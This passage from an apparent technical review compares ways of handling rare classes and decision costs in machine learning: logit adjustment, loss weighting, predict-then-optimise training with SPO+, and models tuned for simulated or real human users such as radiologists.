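The version used in the loss adds τ log π to each logit during training and leaves it out afterwards. A rare class has a very negative log π, so the network has to give it a higher score to compensate, and that higher score remains when the term is removed. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) presents both formulas as alternatives. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes Menon and colleagues' method as consistent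 with minimising balanced error, the average of the error rates of all classes. The two versions therefore have the same objective, but only the one in the loss can change the features.

Later work found that networks trained with a correction in the loss still benefit from a second correction after training. The correction in *Prior2Posterior* (2024) uses the average probability that the trained network gives each class instead of the class's share of the training data. It raised accuracy by between 0.22 and 1.67 points on twelve combinations of method and data set, most of which already corrected for rare classes. The gains are small, but they suggest that rebalanced training often leaves a network's outputs somewhat different from what its designer wanted.

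In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained networks with the correction in the loss, then froze the backbone and retrained the classifier on balanced batches. Accuracy on rare classes rose by 5.15 points on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes are a hundred times as common as others, by 6.92 points on ImageNet-LT, and by 9.78 points on Places-LT, a collection of scenes.

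In theory, their second stage corrects for rarity twice, because it uses balanced batches and keeps the handicap in the loss. Part of the gain on rare classes may therefore come from favouring them too strongly. This would fit the results on ImageNet-LT, where accuracy on rare classes rose but overall accuracy fell. On the CIFAR data sets, however, overall accuracy stayed the same or improved. Terven and colleagues compared each network with itself before retraining, so their main results do not show whether the handicap had harmed the backbone's features.

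Correcting the scores after training also has limits. *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (2026) proves that adding a fixed amount to each class's score sometimes cannot put the classes in the right order. Suppose a network scores class A above class B by 2 points on one image, where B is the better answer, and by 1 point on another, where A is. Raising B by more than 2 points corrects the first image but makes the second wrong. The paper proposes a correction that also depends on which two classes are being compared.

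Very small classes cause a further problem for both versions. Each assumes that a class's frequency can change between training and use, but not what its images look like. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that with so few training images, a network may generalise badly to new images of a rare class. Changing the loss or the cut-off doesn't supply the missing examples. Corrections after training do need little computation, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) credits them with decent gains for the amount they use.

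### Weights in last-layer retraining

Retraining only the classifier leaves few parameters to adjust, so the model often cannot fit its data perfectly and weighting the loss still has an effect. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) worked out which weights minimize worst-class error in this case, meaning the higher of the model's error rates on two classes.

The usual weight on the rare class is the ratio of the two classes' frequencies. Stromberg and colleagues show that the best weight is larger when data are scarce. Let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of the rare and common class, and let δ be the number of features divided by the number of examples. For squared-error loss and normally distributed features, the best weight is:

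π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) × δ/(2π₊ − δ)

If the rare class makes up 20 percent of the data and there are five examples per feature, the usual weight is 4 and the best weight is 7. The formula applies only when the number of features per example (δ) is less than twice the rare class's share of the data (2π₊). With less data, no weight equalises the two error rates in the simulations, and the best choice is the largest possible weight.

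Stromberg and colleagues compared their weights with other weights and with downsampling, which discards examples of the common class until both classes are the same size. They did not compare their weights with moving the cut-off of an unweighted model. The figures below for that comparison are calculated from their formulas, for the same 20 percent share and five examples per feature, with the two class averages 4 standard deviations apart.

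| Method | Worst-class error |
|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% |
| Downsampling | 9.1% |
| Best weights | 5.5% |
| No weights, with the cut-off moved to the midpoint between the classes | 4.2% |

Weights remove much of the error, but moving the cut-off removes more because weighting wastes about a third of the data. According to the formulas, a model with the best weights performs exactly as well as an unweighted model trained on a balanced data set 64 percent as large. Autor and colleagues considered and rejected this kind of statistical inefficiency as an explanation for their X-ray results. The advantage of moving the cut-off shrinks as the data grow, and with unlimited data both methods have an error of 2.3 percent, as expected from the equivalence of weights and thresholds. In practice, a designer would also have to estimate the midpoint, which the calculation assumes she knows.

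Stromberg and colleagues also tested their weights on photographs, retraining the last layer of a ResNet34 network on small samples. In one task, 21 percent of celebrity portraits showed straight hair. In another, 9 percent of images showed aeroplanes and the rest showed trucks. With 20 examples, their larger weights gave a lower worst-class error than the usual ratio. With 1,000 portraits, their formula gave nearly the same weight as the usual ratio. Neither weight was the best, which they attribute to differences between the retraining and test images or to poor generalisation.

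### Decision trees with limited depth

The best evidence for weighting comes from decision trees. *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification* (Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet, 2026) scored trees by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and recall is the share of positive cases that the system flags. The curve shows both at every cut-off. Like an ROC curve, it doesn't change when a designer converts the outputs to reflect how harmful each kind of error is, so any difference between the curves of weighted and unweighted trees must come from what the trees learned.

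In theory, weighting often makes no difference. If a tree is large enough to learn the true probabilities, weights change its outputs but not their order. Sakho and colleagues also proved that weighted and unweighted trees of limited depth lie on the same curve when there is one feature, unlimited data and a probability that rises steadily with the feature.

Weighted and unweighted trees split the cases at different points. If the probability rises from 5 to 25 percent as the feature goes from 0 to 1, an unweighted tree makes its first split at 0.50. If weights make the two classes equally important, the formula puts the first split at 0.43, so the higher-risk group covers more of the feature's range.

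Reweighting makes a difference when a few positive cases form a narrow, isolated peak. In one simulation, the probability of a positive case was high at both ends of the feature's range and low in between, apart from a peak in the middle. Unweighted trees limited to four levels of splits missed most such peaks, while weighted trees found nearly all of them and had better precision-recall curves. Gans's comparability assumption excludes this kind of case, because the weights change which distinctions a small tree makes.

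Sakho and colleagues found a similar pattern on real data. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on four data sets, including one of 284,315 credit card payments, of which 0.2 percent were positive cases. Weighting improved the results on the credit card data when the trees were limited to two levels, but it made a negligible difference on all four data sets when the trees were fully grown.

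They also propose a way to predict whether weights will help. For each positive case, a designer measures D⁺, the average distance to the nearest other positive cases, and D⁻, the average distance to the nearest negative ones. She computes (D⁻ − D⁺)/(D⁻ + D⁺), which is close to 1 if the case belongs to an isolated cluster. The credit card data had many values near 1. Four data sets are too few to establish the test's reliability, and a designer who can use deeper trees may not need it.

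### Risk predictions in medicine

A doctor may need the predicted risk as well as a decision. Lazic (2025), in *A Weighted-Likelihood Framework for Class Imbalance in Bayesian Prediction Models*, argues for weights but also reports how they affect both. He simulated 100 cases, 13 of them positive, and fitted a logistic regression with two features, once without weights and once with weights inversely proportional to class frequency. He classified cases with a cut-off of 50 percent.

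Weighting raised balanced accuracy, the average of the two classes' accuracy rates, from 0.57 to 0.69. The weighted model detected 69 percent of positive cases instead of 15 percent, but accuracy on negative cases fell from 99 to 68 percent. The area under the ROC curve was 0.83 for both models, so weighting did not noticeably improve how well the model separated the classes. Weighting also doubled the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.18, so the predicted probabilities were much less accurate.

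Most of that inaccuracy was predictable. The weights should raise every prediction's log-odds by ln(0.87/0.13), or 1.90, and a calibration check showed that the predictions needed a correction of about −2.00. Dividing out the weights, as in Caplin and colleagues' method, would therefore remove most of the error. Lazic cites van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022), among others, who warn that correcting for class imbalance by any method can miscalibrate predictions. He considers this a serious problem if the imbalance in the training data matches that in the population in which doctors will use the model.

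Lazic accepts that a different cut-off could improve the unweighted model's results, but he objects that cut-offs chosen after training are often unstable. This objection applies to cut-offs that a designer tunes on her data, but the cut-off equivalent to his weights needs no tuning. It is the base rate of 13 percent, which she must already know to set the weights.

His real data set had 96 drug compounds in three categories of liver toxicity. Weighting raised balanced accuracy only from 0.65 to 0.66. With weights, the model detected 52 percent of the most toxic compounds instead of 22 percent, but its accuracy on the other compounds fell from 93 to 79 percent. The area under the ROC curve for separating the most toxic compounds from the rest was 0.76 without weights and 0.75 with them, so the weights had again mainly moved the cut-off.

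### Comparison of the results

| Model | Objective scored | Which did better | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained until they fit cats and dogs perfectly (Byrd and Lipton; Vo) | Share of images given each label | No ex post comparison; weights lost their effect | No clear effect by the end of training |
| ResNeXt-50 on ImageNet-LT (Kang and colleagues) | Accuracy with all classes equal | Adjusting the classifier after natural training | 49.4% against 47.2% for the best rebalanced training |
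| Networks mostly corrected for rare classes already (*Prior2Posterior*) | Accuracy | Adding an ex post correction | 0.22 to 1.67 points |
| Networks with the correction in the loss (Terven and colleagues) | Accuracy on rare classes | Retraining the classifier afterwards | 5.15 to 9.78 points |
| Last-layer retraining (Stromberg and colleagues) | Worst-class error | Weights beat no weights; a moved cut-off beats both in their model | 9.4% without weights, 5.5% with weights, 4.2% with a moved cut-off |
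| Shallow trees on data with isolated peaks (Sakho and colleagues) | Area under the precision-recall curve | Weighted | Visible in plots |
| Fully grown random forests (Sakho and colleagues) | Area under the precision-recall curve | Neither | Negligible |
| Logistic regression on simulated cases (Lazic) | Balanced accuracy at a 50% cut-off | Weighted, against an unweighted model with the same cut-off | 0.69 against 0.57 |
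| The same logistic regression (Lazic) | Area under the ROC curve | Neither | 0.83 for both |

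## Experiments that train on the cost of the decision

In routing, stocking and scheduling, researchers often recommend training a predictor directly on the cost of the decisions its predictions lead to, contrary to what the classifier experiments suggest. They report that this decision-focused training produces better decisions than training for accuracy. It tends to help when the model is too simple to fit the data and the system acts on its predictions without correcting them. With a more flexible model, training for accuracy often leads to equally good or better decisions.

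### Predict-then-optimise and regret

A delivery company that wants the fastest route doesn't know today's travel times. It uses a model to predict the time for each road from features such as the weather, then post-processes the predictions with an optimisation program (the solver), which returns the route with the lowest predicted total time. Researchers call this predict-then-optimise.

Let c be the list of true costs, ĉ the predicted costs and S the set of allowed decisions. A decision w could be a list with a 1 for each road on the route and a 0 for every other road, so that its total cost is cᵀw. Write w*(ĉ) for the decision in S with the lowest predicted cost. The regret is the extra cost of acting on the prediction instead of the truth:

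regret = cᵀw*(ĉ) − cᵀw*(c)

Suppose one route takes 30 minutes and another takes 40. If a model predicts 35 and 33 minutes, it is fairly accurate, but a driver who follows it takes the slower route, for a regret of 10 minutes. Predictions of 60 and 80 minutes would be far too high but would cause no regret, because the driver would still choose the faster route.

The second term of the regret does not depend on the model, so minimising average regret is the same as minimising the average cost of the decisions. If that cost is what the designer cares about, regret measures external alignment directly.

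*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) explains that the solver divides all possible predictions into regions, one for each decision that could be optimal. A prediction error causes regret only if it moves the prediction into another region. Multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive number never does this, so regret depends on the relative sizes of the predicted costs, not their overall level.

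When the total cost is linear, as it is for routes, the solver needs only the average cost of each road given the features. Stocking problems require more than an average. If an item costs 2 to order and each lost sale costs 10, a shop should order enough to meet demand on 80 percent of days, because (10 − 2)/10 is 0.8. A model trained on squared error predicts average demand, and the shop cannot work out the right quantity from that alone, however accurate the prediction is.

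### A loss with no slope

In an invented example, a system decides whether to act in cases where a feature x is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. Acting has a payoff of 1 when x is 0 or 1 and −20 when x is 2, and not acting has a payoff of 0. The best policy is to act only when x is 0 or 1, for an average payoff of 0.67.

The least-squares line, which minimises average squared error, is 4.5 − 10.5x. It predicts payoffs of 4.5, −6 and −16.5 at x = 0, 1 and 2. A system that acts whenever the prediction is positive acts only at x = 0 and misses the gain at x = 1. The line 1.5 − x predicts 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the system makes the right decision at all three points. Its average squared error is about 127, roughly five times the least-squares line's 24.5.

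An engineer could try to find the better line by training on regret. The table shows the average regret of every line of the form b − x.

| Value of b | Cases where the system acts | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | None | 0.67 |
| Between 0 and 1 | x = 0 | 0.33 |
| Between 1 and 2 | x = 0 and x = 1 | 0 |
| Above 2 | All | 6.67 |

Like the hospital's decision-based loss, regret is flat within each row and jumps between rows. Training that starts at b = 0.5 stays there because the gradient is zero, and at the jumps the gradient is undefined. Regret has the same shape in routing, where the best route stays fixed while the predictions change, then switches abruptly to another.

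Some problems do not have this difficulty. In a portfolio problem with a smooth penalty for risk, for example, the best allocation shifts gradually with the predicted returns, so an engineer can differentiate through the solver. For routing and other linear problems, researchers usually replace regret with a surrogate loss that is easier to minimise.

### The SPO+ surrogate

Elmachtoub and Grigas developed the best-known surrogate, SPO+, where SPO stands for "smart predict-then-optimise". It is:

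SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of (cᵀw − 2ĉᵀw) + 2ĉᵀw*(c) − cᵀw*(c)

The formula comes from adding 2ĉᵀw*(ĉ) to the regret and subtracting it again. Two substitutions then remove w*(ĉ), the part that jumps:

- The quantity cᵀw*(ĉ) − 2ĉᵀw*(ĉ) becomes the largest value that cᵀw − 2ĉᵀw takes for any allowed decision.
- The quantity 2ĉᵀw*(ĉ) becomes 2ĉᵀw*(c). This is at least as large, because w*(ĉ) is the cheapest decision under the predicted costs.

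Neither substitution can lower the total, so SPO+ is never smaller than the regret. It is also convex in the prediction, and training can follow its slope, 2[w*(c) − w*(2ĉ − c)]. To compute that slope, the solver must find the best decision for the costs 2ĉ − c once for each training example at every step.

In the three-point example, the cost is the payoff with its sign reversed. For a predicted payoff of ŷ, SPO+ reduces to max(0, 1 − 2ŷ) when the true payoff is 1 and max(0, 20 + 2ŷ) when it is −20. The loss is zero when the prediction has the right sign and is at least half the size of the true payoff. The line 11 − 10.5x predicts 11, 0.5 and −10, which gives zero loss at all three points, so minimising SPO+ leads to the right decisions.

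But a lower SPO+ loss does not always mean lower regret. The line 1.5 − x has an average SPO+ loss of 6.33 because its prediction of −0.5 is much too close to zero. The least-squares line makes worse decisions overall but has an average SPO+ loss of 4.33.

### Recalibrating the least-squares line

The line that SPO+ found, 11 − 10.5x, is the least-squares line raised by 6.5. A designer could get the same decisions by keeping the least-squares line and acting whenever its prediction is above −6.5. She could also recalibrate it by replacing each output with the average payoff of the cases that received it. The outputs 4.5, −6 and −16.5 would become 1, 1 and −20, and acting on positive values would be optimal. The least-squares line already separated the cases worth acting on from the rest, and only the rule for using its output was wrong.

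Liu's own illustration has the same structure. A driver chooses between a route with a fixed cost of 1 and a route whose cost depends on a feature x. A driver who follows the least-squares line switches routes at x = 4, but should switch at around x = 1. The line has a different value at every x, so moving the threshold would correct this error too.

Recalibration fails when the model gives the same output for cases that need different actions. Suppose the utility of acting is 1, −20 and 1 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The least-squares line then predicts −6 for every case.

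| Method | Predictions | Cases where the system acts | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line | −6, −6, −6 | None | 0 |
| Least-squares line, recalibrated | −6, −6, −6 | None | 0 |
| Line with the lowest regret, such as 0.5 − x | 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | x = 0 | 0.33 |
| Line with the lowest SPO+ loss | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | All | −6 |
| Least-squares quadratic curve | 1, −20, 1 | x = 0 and x = 2 | 0.67 |

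Training on regret gives the best decisions a line can give, and no change to the least-squares line's output could match them. SPO+ gives the worst result in the table, because raising the predictions for two profitable cases lowers its loss by more than the one harmful case raises it. A quadratic curve fits all three payoffs, so training it on squared error gives better decisions than any line can.

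Elmachtoub and Grigas showed that, under some regularity conditions, minimising SPO+ also minimises regret if the model class contains the true average costs, which it doesn't in this example. In *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) point out that they expect ordinary prediction to do better when the model class does contain those costs.

### Theory for models that can fit the truth

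A model class is well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true relationship, and misspecified otherwise. Lines are misspecified in both three-point examples. With a well-specified class and unlimited data, ordinary prediction and training on regret both lead to the best decisions, so Hu and colleagues compared how fast each improves with more data.

Their simplest example has a feature x spread evenly between −1 and 1 and an average cost equal to x. The system multiplies the cost by an action it chooses between −1 and 1, so it should choose 1 when x is negative and −1 when x is positive. The model predicts the cost as x − θ, and the correct value of θ is 0. Any other value produces an average regret of θ²/2. Least squares estimates θ with a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the costs and n is the number of examples, so its expected regret is σ²/(2n).

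Training on regret uses less of the information in each example. On a finite sample, regret changes only when θ passes one of the observed values of x, so all values of θ between two neighboring observed values give the same regret, and training cannot distinguish between them. Hu and colleagues simulated both methods 500 times at each of several sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. Regret fell roughly in proportion to 1/n for least squares and to 1/n^0.67 for training on regret. At those rates, a thousand times as much data divides regret by 1,000 for least squares but only by about 100 for training on regret.

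Their general theorems cover linear problems with a well-specified class. The rates depend on how often the best decision is only slightly better than the next best. Suppose the chance of a positive gap smaller than δ shrinks in proportion to δ^α. Ignoring logarithms, the guarantees are then:

- ordinary least squares: n^(−(1+α)/2)
- training on regret: n^(−(1+α)/(2+α))

When near ties can be arbitrarily common, α is 0 and both rates are 1/√n. When α is 1, as in their example, the rate is 1/n for least squares and 1/n^(2/3) for training on the decision's cost. The least-squares guarantee also requires that a small average prediction error imply a small error in almost every case, a condition linear models generally meet. Hu and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee a faster rate than n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) if it assumes only that the class of policies contains the best one. Ordinary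 prediction improves on that rate because it also uses the assumed form of the relationship between features and costs.

If that assumption is wrong, least squares can lose its advantage. Training on regret still approaches the best decisions the model class allows, but least squares may converge to a line that fits well on average and leads to bad decisions.

### Theory for models that are slightly wrong

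*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub and Lam, 2023) extended the comparison to nonlinear costs. In its version of ordinary prediction, the designer fits a probability distribution by maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising log loss, then chooses the best decision under that distribution. In the integrated version, she picks the distribution whose decisions would have had the lowest cost on past data.

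With enough data and a well-specified model, ordinary estimation is less likely than integrated training to exceed any given level of regret, so it is better across the whole distribution of outcomes, not just on average. Integrated training does better when the model is misspecified. A third method, sample average approximation, skips the model and picks the decision that would have performed best on past data. Where it applies, it does worst of the three when the model is well specified and best when the model is misspecified.

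These results concern very large samples, where even a tiny flaw in the model reverses the ranking. Since every real model has some flaw, a designer might conclude that she should always train on the decision. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, show why that would be a mistake with limited data. They approximate each method's regret as a sum of three terms:

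- ordinary estimation: κ₁ + A/√n + G₁/n
- integrated training: κ₂ + 0 + G₂/n

Here κ₁ and κ₂ are the regrets that would remain with unlimited data, A is a random term with mean zero, and G₁ and G₂ are random terms that reflect estimation error. Integrated training is always at least as good on the first two terms, because κ₂ is never larger than κ₁ and the middle term for integrated training is zero. When the model is well specified or nearly so, ordinary estimation has the smaller final term.

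To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose κ₁ exceeds κ₂ by 0.01, and G₁ and G₂ average 1 and 3. The middle term averages zero and drops out, so the two methods have the same average regret at 200 examples. With 100 examples, average regret exceeds κ₂ by 0.02 for ordinary estimation and by 0.03 for integrated training. With 1,000 examples, the figures are 0.011 and 0.003. A flaw that is negligible in a small study can therefore decide the comparison once a company has collected years of records.

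Elmachtoub and colleagues derive their formal results for the chance that regret exceeds a given level. With a slightly flawed model, integrated training can have lower typical regret than ordinary estimation but a greater chance of very large regret. A designer who mainly fears a rare disaster might then prefer ordinary estimation despite its slightly higher typical regret.

### Routes across a grid

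Hu and colleagues also compared least squares with SPO+ on a simulated routing problem, using three types of model. The task was to cross a five-by-five grid with 40 road segments, whose average costs were fifth-degree polynomials of five features. They trained both methods on 50 to 1,000 examples and repeated the experiment 50 times with new data.

| Model | Can it represent the true costs? | Method with lower regret |
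|---|---|---|
| Linear model with the right polynomial terms | Yes | Least squares |
| Linear model with only the five raw features | No | SPO+ |
| Flexible kernel model | Only approximately | Least squares |

SPO+ had the lowest regret with the restricted linear model, but that regret could still be high in absolute terms. Least squares with the kernel model, which can approximate many curved relationships, had regret close to that achieved with the right polynomial. In this problem, improving the model reduced regret more than improving the loss did.

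The comparison with the kernel model may somewhat overstate SPO+'s regret, because training was so slow that Hu and colleagues switched to an approximate method for sample sizes above 500. SPO+ is also a surrogate for regret, so the experiment does not show how a model with the lowest possible training regret would have performed.

### Mixing prediction loss with decision loss

Decision-focused training can also fail because the loss gives too little guidance. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, tried to solve this by combining the decision loss with the prediction loss. In their portfolio task, they measured the curvature of the decision loss early in training and found it close to zero in most directions. Adding the prediction loss gave training a more curved surface to follow.

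A simple sum has its own problem. The gradient of the prediction loss was typically 10 to 1,000 times as large as that of the decision loss, and in their advertising task the two often pointed in conflicting directions. The prediction loss then determines nearly every step. Jeon and colleagues instead scale both gradients to length 1, giving u_pred and u_dec, and move in the direction of:

α × u_pred + u_dec

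The step length depends on the geometric mean of the two original gradient lengths. In one version, α stays at 1, so each step bisects the angle between the two gradients. In the other, α falls from almost 1 to almost 0 around the fiftieth epoch, and training then follows the decision loss.

Jeon and colleagues tested this on three kinds of task. In the knapsack task, the system chooses the most valuable items that fit within a limit, and the items have either equal or different weights. In the advertising task, it spreads a budget across websites to reach as many users as possible, and a harder version adds 500 random click rates for the model to predict. The portfolio task balances return against risk. The table gives regret as a share of a worst-case regret that they defined for each task, averaged over repeated runs. "Fixed mix" is the best of five weighted sums of the two losses.

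| Task | Prediction loss | Decision loss | Fixed mix | Bisected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, equal weights | 0.258 ± 0.318 | 0.190 ± 0.301 | 0.063 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.047 |
| Knapsack, different weights | 0.360 ± 0.265 | 0.330 ± 0.262 | 0.219 ± 0.121 | 0.201 ± 0.128 |
| Advertising | 0.425 ± 0.236 | 0.163 ± 0.163 | 0.168 ± 0.186 | 0.102 ± 0.073 |
| Advertising, 500 extra click rates | 0.577 ± 0.044 | 0.387 ± 0.136 | 0.338 ± 0.135 | 0.278 ± 0.071 |
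| Portfolio | 0.515 ± 0.012 | 0.517 ± 0.017 | 0.509 ± 0.012 | 0.504 ± 0.011 |

Jeon and colleagues describe the ± figures as standard errors, but at least one of them cannot be. The standard error of ten values between 0 and 1 is at most about 0.17, and the first row lists 0.318. If the figures are standard deviations over ten runs, the decision loss outperforms the prediction loss on the basic advertising task by nearly three standard errors. Bisecting the gradients improves on the decision loss by only about one standard error on that task, and by about two on the harder version.

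The results differed on the knapsack task with equal weights. Training on each loss alone gave a regret whose spread across runs was larger than its average, which suggests that a few runs went badly wrong. Even a mix with 1 percent of the weight on the decision loss had a regret of 0.063. Mixing may help on this task mainly by preventing failed runs.

On the basic advertising task, the version that kept the prediction loss throughout training did about as well as the one that phased it out, with regrets of 0.102 and 0.100 respectively.

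The networks for the knapsack and advertising tasks were small, with one hidden layer of 10 units. A network that small may be able to represent only some aspects of the data, which favours a loss that reflects the decision. The portfolio network had 500 hidden units, and the two basic methods performed almost equally well on that task. Jeon and colleagues instead attribute that result to accurate predictions mattering more directly for portfolios. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the task and the size of the network changed together.

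### Training with fewer calls to the solver

Most decision-focused methods run the solver repeatedly during training, which is slow when a single problem takes minutes to solve. Two recent methods run the solver less often or not at all.

Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, change the squared error to reflect what matters in any linear problem. The model learns the direction of the cost vector, because its overall length has no effect on the decision, and examples with larger costs get more weight, because mistakes on them cost more. For a true cost vector y, the loss is:

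‖y‖ × ‖ŷ − y/‖y‖‖²

If two roads take 3 and 4 minutes, the target is (0.6, 0.8) and the weight is 5. If they take 30 and 40 minutes, the target is the same but the weight is 50. For any given features, the best prediction is the average cost vector divided by the average length of the cost vectors. This prediction points in the same direction as the average cost vector, so a model that can represent it makes the same decisions as ordinary least squares would with the true averages. The weights can change the decisions only when the model can't represent the best prediction or there is too little data to learn it. Wan and Liu report decisions about as good as those from leading methods, with training times orders of magnitude shorter.

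Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025), in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, run the solver only occasionally, to find a shadow price for each limited resource. A shadow price is how much the total value would rise with one more unit of that resource. Between runs, the training program reduces each option's predicted value by the shadow price of the resources it uses. It then replaces the choice of the highest-scoring option with a smooth approximation whose slope can be used in training. On matching and knapsack problems, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues report that the method matched or beat leading decision-focused methods with far fewer calls to the solver.

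### Differences from the classifier experiments

The flexibility of the model explains much of the disagreement. The X-ray and photograph experiments used large pretrained networks, which can represent far more patterns than a line or a network with ten hidden units. Their errors probably come more from the data and the training than from the range of functions they can represent, so the theory for well-specified models, which favours ordinary prediction, applies more closely to them. In Sakho and colleagues' experiments with trees, too, weights helped only some of the shallow trees, which are less flexible than deep ones.

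The two lines of research also differ in how they process the ordinary model's outputs. Autor and colleagues converted the unweighted networks' outputs to suit the designer's costs, whereas in predict-then-optimise experiments the solver usually treats the ordinary model's predictions as true. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Jeon and colleagues compared decision-focused training with a recalibrated ordinary model. Some of the advantage of decision-focused training may therefore come from correcting the output, as in the first three-point example, rather than from learning more useful distinctions.

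That correction is harder for a router than for a classifier. A designer can recalibrate a classifier that has two actions and one predicted number by moving a threshold. For a router with 40 road segments, she has to estimate the average cost of each segment for every combination of 40 predictions, which can take as much data as training the original model. Decision-focused training may therefore be the more practical way to correct a simple model, even where recalibration would work in principle. Omniprediction still needs a sufficiently rich model, because its guarantee is only as strong as the comparison class.

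The comparison is less direct because the weighted log loss in the X-ray experiments is smooth, so those networks did not face the zero gradients that stop training on regret. Autor and colleagues attribute the poor results to a flattened loss, which would be a milder version of the same problem. Jeon and colleagues' remedy was to train on an ordinary prediction loss alongside the decision loss, but Autor and colleagues did not test that combination on their classifiers.

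## Experiments with people who act on the model's output

In the routing experiments, a solver turned every prediction into the decision with the lowest predicted cost. A doctor or loan officer may instead accept a model's advice, ignore it, or combine it badly with what she already knows, so the designer can't assume that she applies the best threshold. The designer can respond by training a different model or by changing how the user sees the output. Experiments with real users have mostly tested changes to the display, while support for changing the training comes largely from simulated users and theory.

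When a user can either accept a model's recommendation or work out the right answer herself, a model with a lower loss can produce worse results. Suppose a correct decision has a utility of 1, a mistake has a utility of −1, and working out the answer takes effort that reduces her utility by 0.5. She then accepts only recommendations with at least 75 percent confidence. One model is 74 percent confident in every case. Another is 80 percent confident in half of the cases and 60 percent in the rest, and both are calibrated. The first model has higher accuracy (74 percent against 70) and a lower log loss (0.573 against 0.587), but the user works out every answer herself, for an average utility of 0.50. With the second model, she accepts half of the recommendations and averages 0.55.

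*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives general conditions under which people make better decisions with a less accurate model because its confidence scores better distinguish its correct answers from its mistakes. The paper's experiment confirmed that people decide better when the scores make this distinction well.

### Training a model for a simulated user

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, put a user of this kind into the training loss. Their simulated user is right with probability a when she solves a case herself, which costs her λ in effort. A correct decision is worth 1 and a mistake costs β. If the model's confidence is p, accepting its advice has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p)β, and solving the case has one of a − (1 − a)β − λ. She therefore accepts when:

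p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

In the main experiments, a is 1, λ is 0.5 and β is 1, which gives the 75 percent threshold. The new loss is the negative of what Bansal and colleagues call expected team utility. For a case with true class y, that utility is (1 + β)h_y − β if the user accepts, where h_y is the probability the model gave to y. If she solves the case herself, it is a constant, here 0.5.

The constant makes the loss flat wherever the model's confidence is low. A randomly initialised classifier had low confidence in most cases, so its gradient was zero and training made no progress. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained each model on log loss first and then continued with the new loss.

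They tested logistic regression and a small neural network on two artificial data sets and four real ones, which covered German loan applicants, FICO credit risk, criminal reoffending and deaths in hospital (MIMIC). The table gives the logistic regression results, averaged over 50 splits of the data. The last column applies the payoffs to the actual outcomes. Each cell gives the figure for log loss first, then the figure for the team loss.

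| Data set | Accuracy | Expected team utility | Payoff from actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 0.729, 0.482 | 0.487, 0.500 | 0.575, 0.500 |
| German loans | 0.754, 0.739 | 0.529, 0.529 | 0.594, 0.575 |
| MIMIC | 0.881, 0.877 | 0.694, 0.760 | 0.800, 0.765 |
| Reoffending | 0.669, 0.499 | 0.485, 0.500 | 0.520, 0.500 |
| Moons (artificial) | 0.885, 0.865 | 0.687, 0.766 | 0.790, 0.784 |
| Scenario1 (artificial) | 0.858, 0.693 | 0.524, 0.626 | 0.593, 0.654 |

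Across both kinds of model, the team loss raised expected team utility in 10 of 12 comparisons. It lowered the payoff from actual outcomes in all eight comparisons on real data.

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between loss and metric. Their expected utility formula rewards false certainty, although they say it encourages calibrated confidence. Once the user accepts a recommendation, the score is linear in the predicted probability, so overconfidence raises it just as it improves absolute error. Suppose the recommendations are right 80 percent of the time. A model that reports 80 percent confidence scores 0.36 on average, and one that reports 100 percent scores 0.60. The user accepts in both cases and receives an average utility of 0.60.

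In the FICO experiment, the retrained model had low confidence in its prediction for every applicant, so the user solved every case herself. Bansal and colleagues thought this might be sensible, because the original model's score of 0.487 was below the 0.5 that she would earn alone. But in actual outcomes, the original model had raised her payoff from 0.5 to 0.575, and retraining removed that benefit.

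To rule out poor optimisation as the cause of the mismatch, Bansal and colleagues cut each real data set to its two most informative features and searched exhaustively for the best linear classifier, but the mismatch remained. When they searched directly for the highest actual payoff, the resulting classifiers did better on new data than those trained with log loss in four of the six data sets, but by no more than 0.007 on any real one. Accuracy and the user's payoff therefore conflict in these data, but only slightly.

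On Scenario1, the neural network trained on log loss had an accuracy of 100 percent but a payoff of only 0.854, which implies that the user redid about 29 percent of the cases because the network's confidence was too low. The team loss raised the payoff to 0.911 but cut accuracy to 90 percent. Scaling up the first network's confidence after training might have raised the payoff further, to nearly 1, but Bansal and colleagues did not test this. They also used no human subjects, and they call studies with real users an important next step.

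### Radiologists with AI predictions

Real experts usually adjust their own opinion towards a prediction, whereas the simulated user either accepts or ignores it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured this adjustment in 227 professional radiologists, mostly recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals.

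The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Each worked under four conditions in random order: the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI was CheXpert, a network trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and it had no access to the clinical history. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some saw each patient only once, some saw the same patients under every condition with at least two weeks in between, and some read each X-ray first without the AI and then with it.

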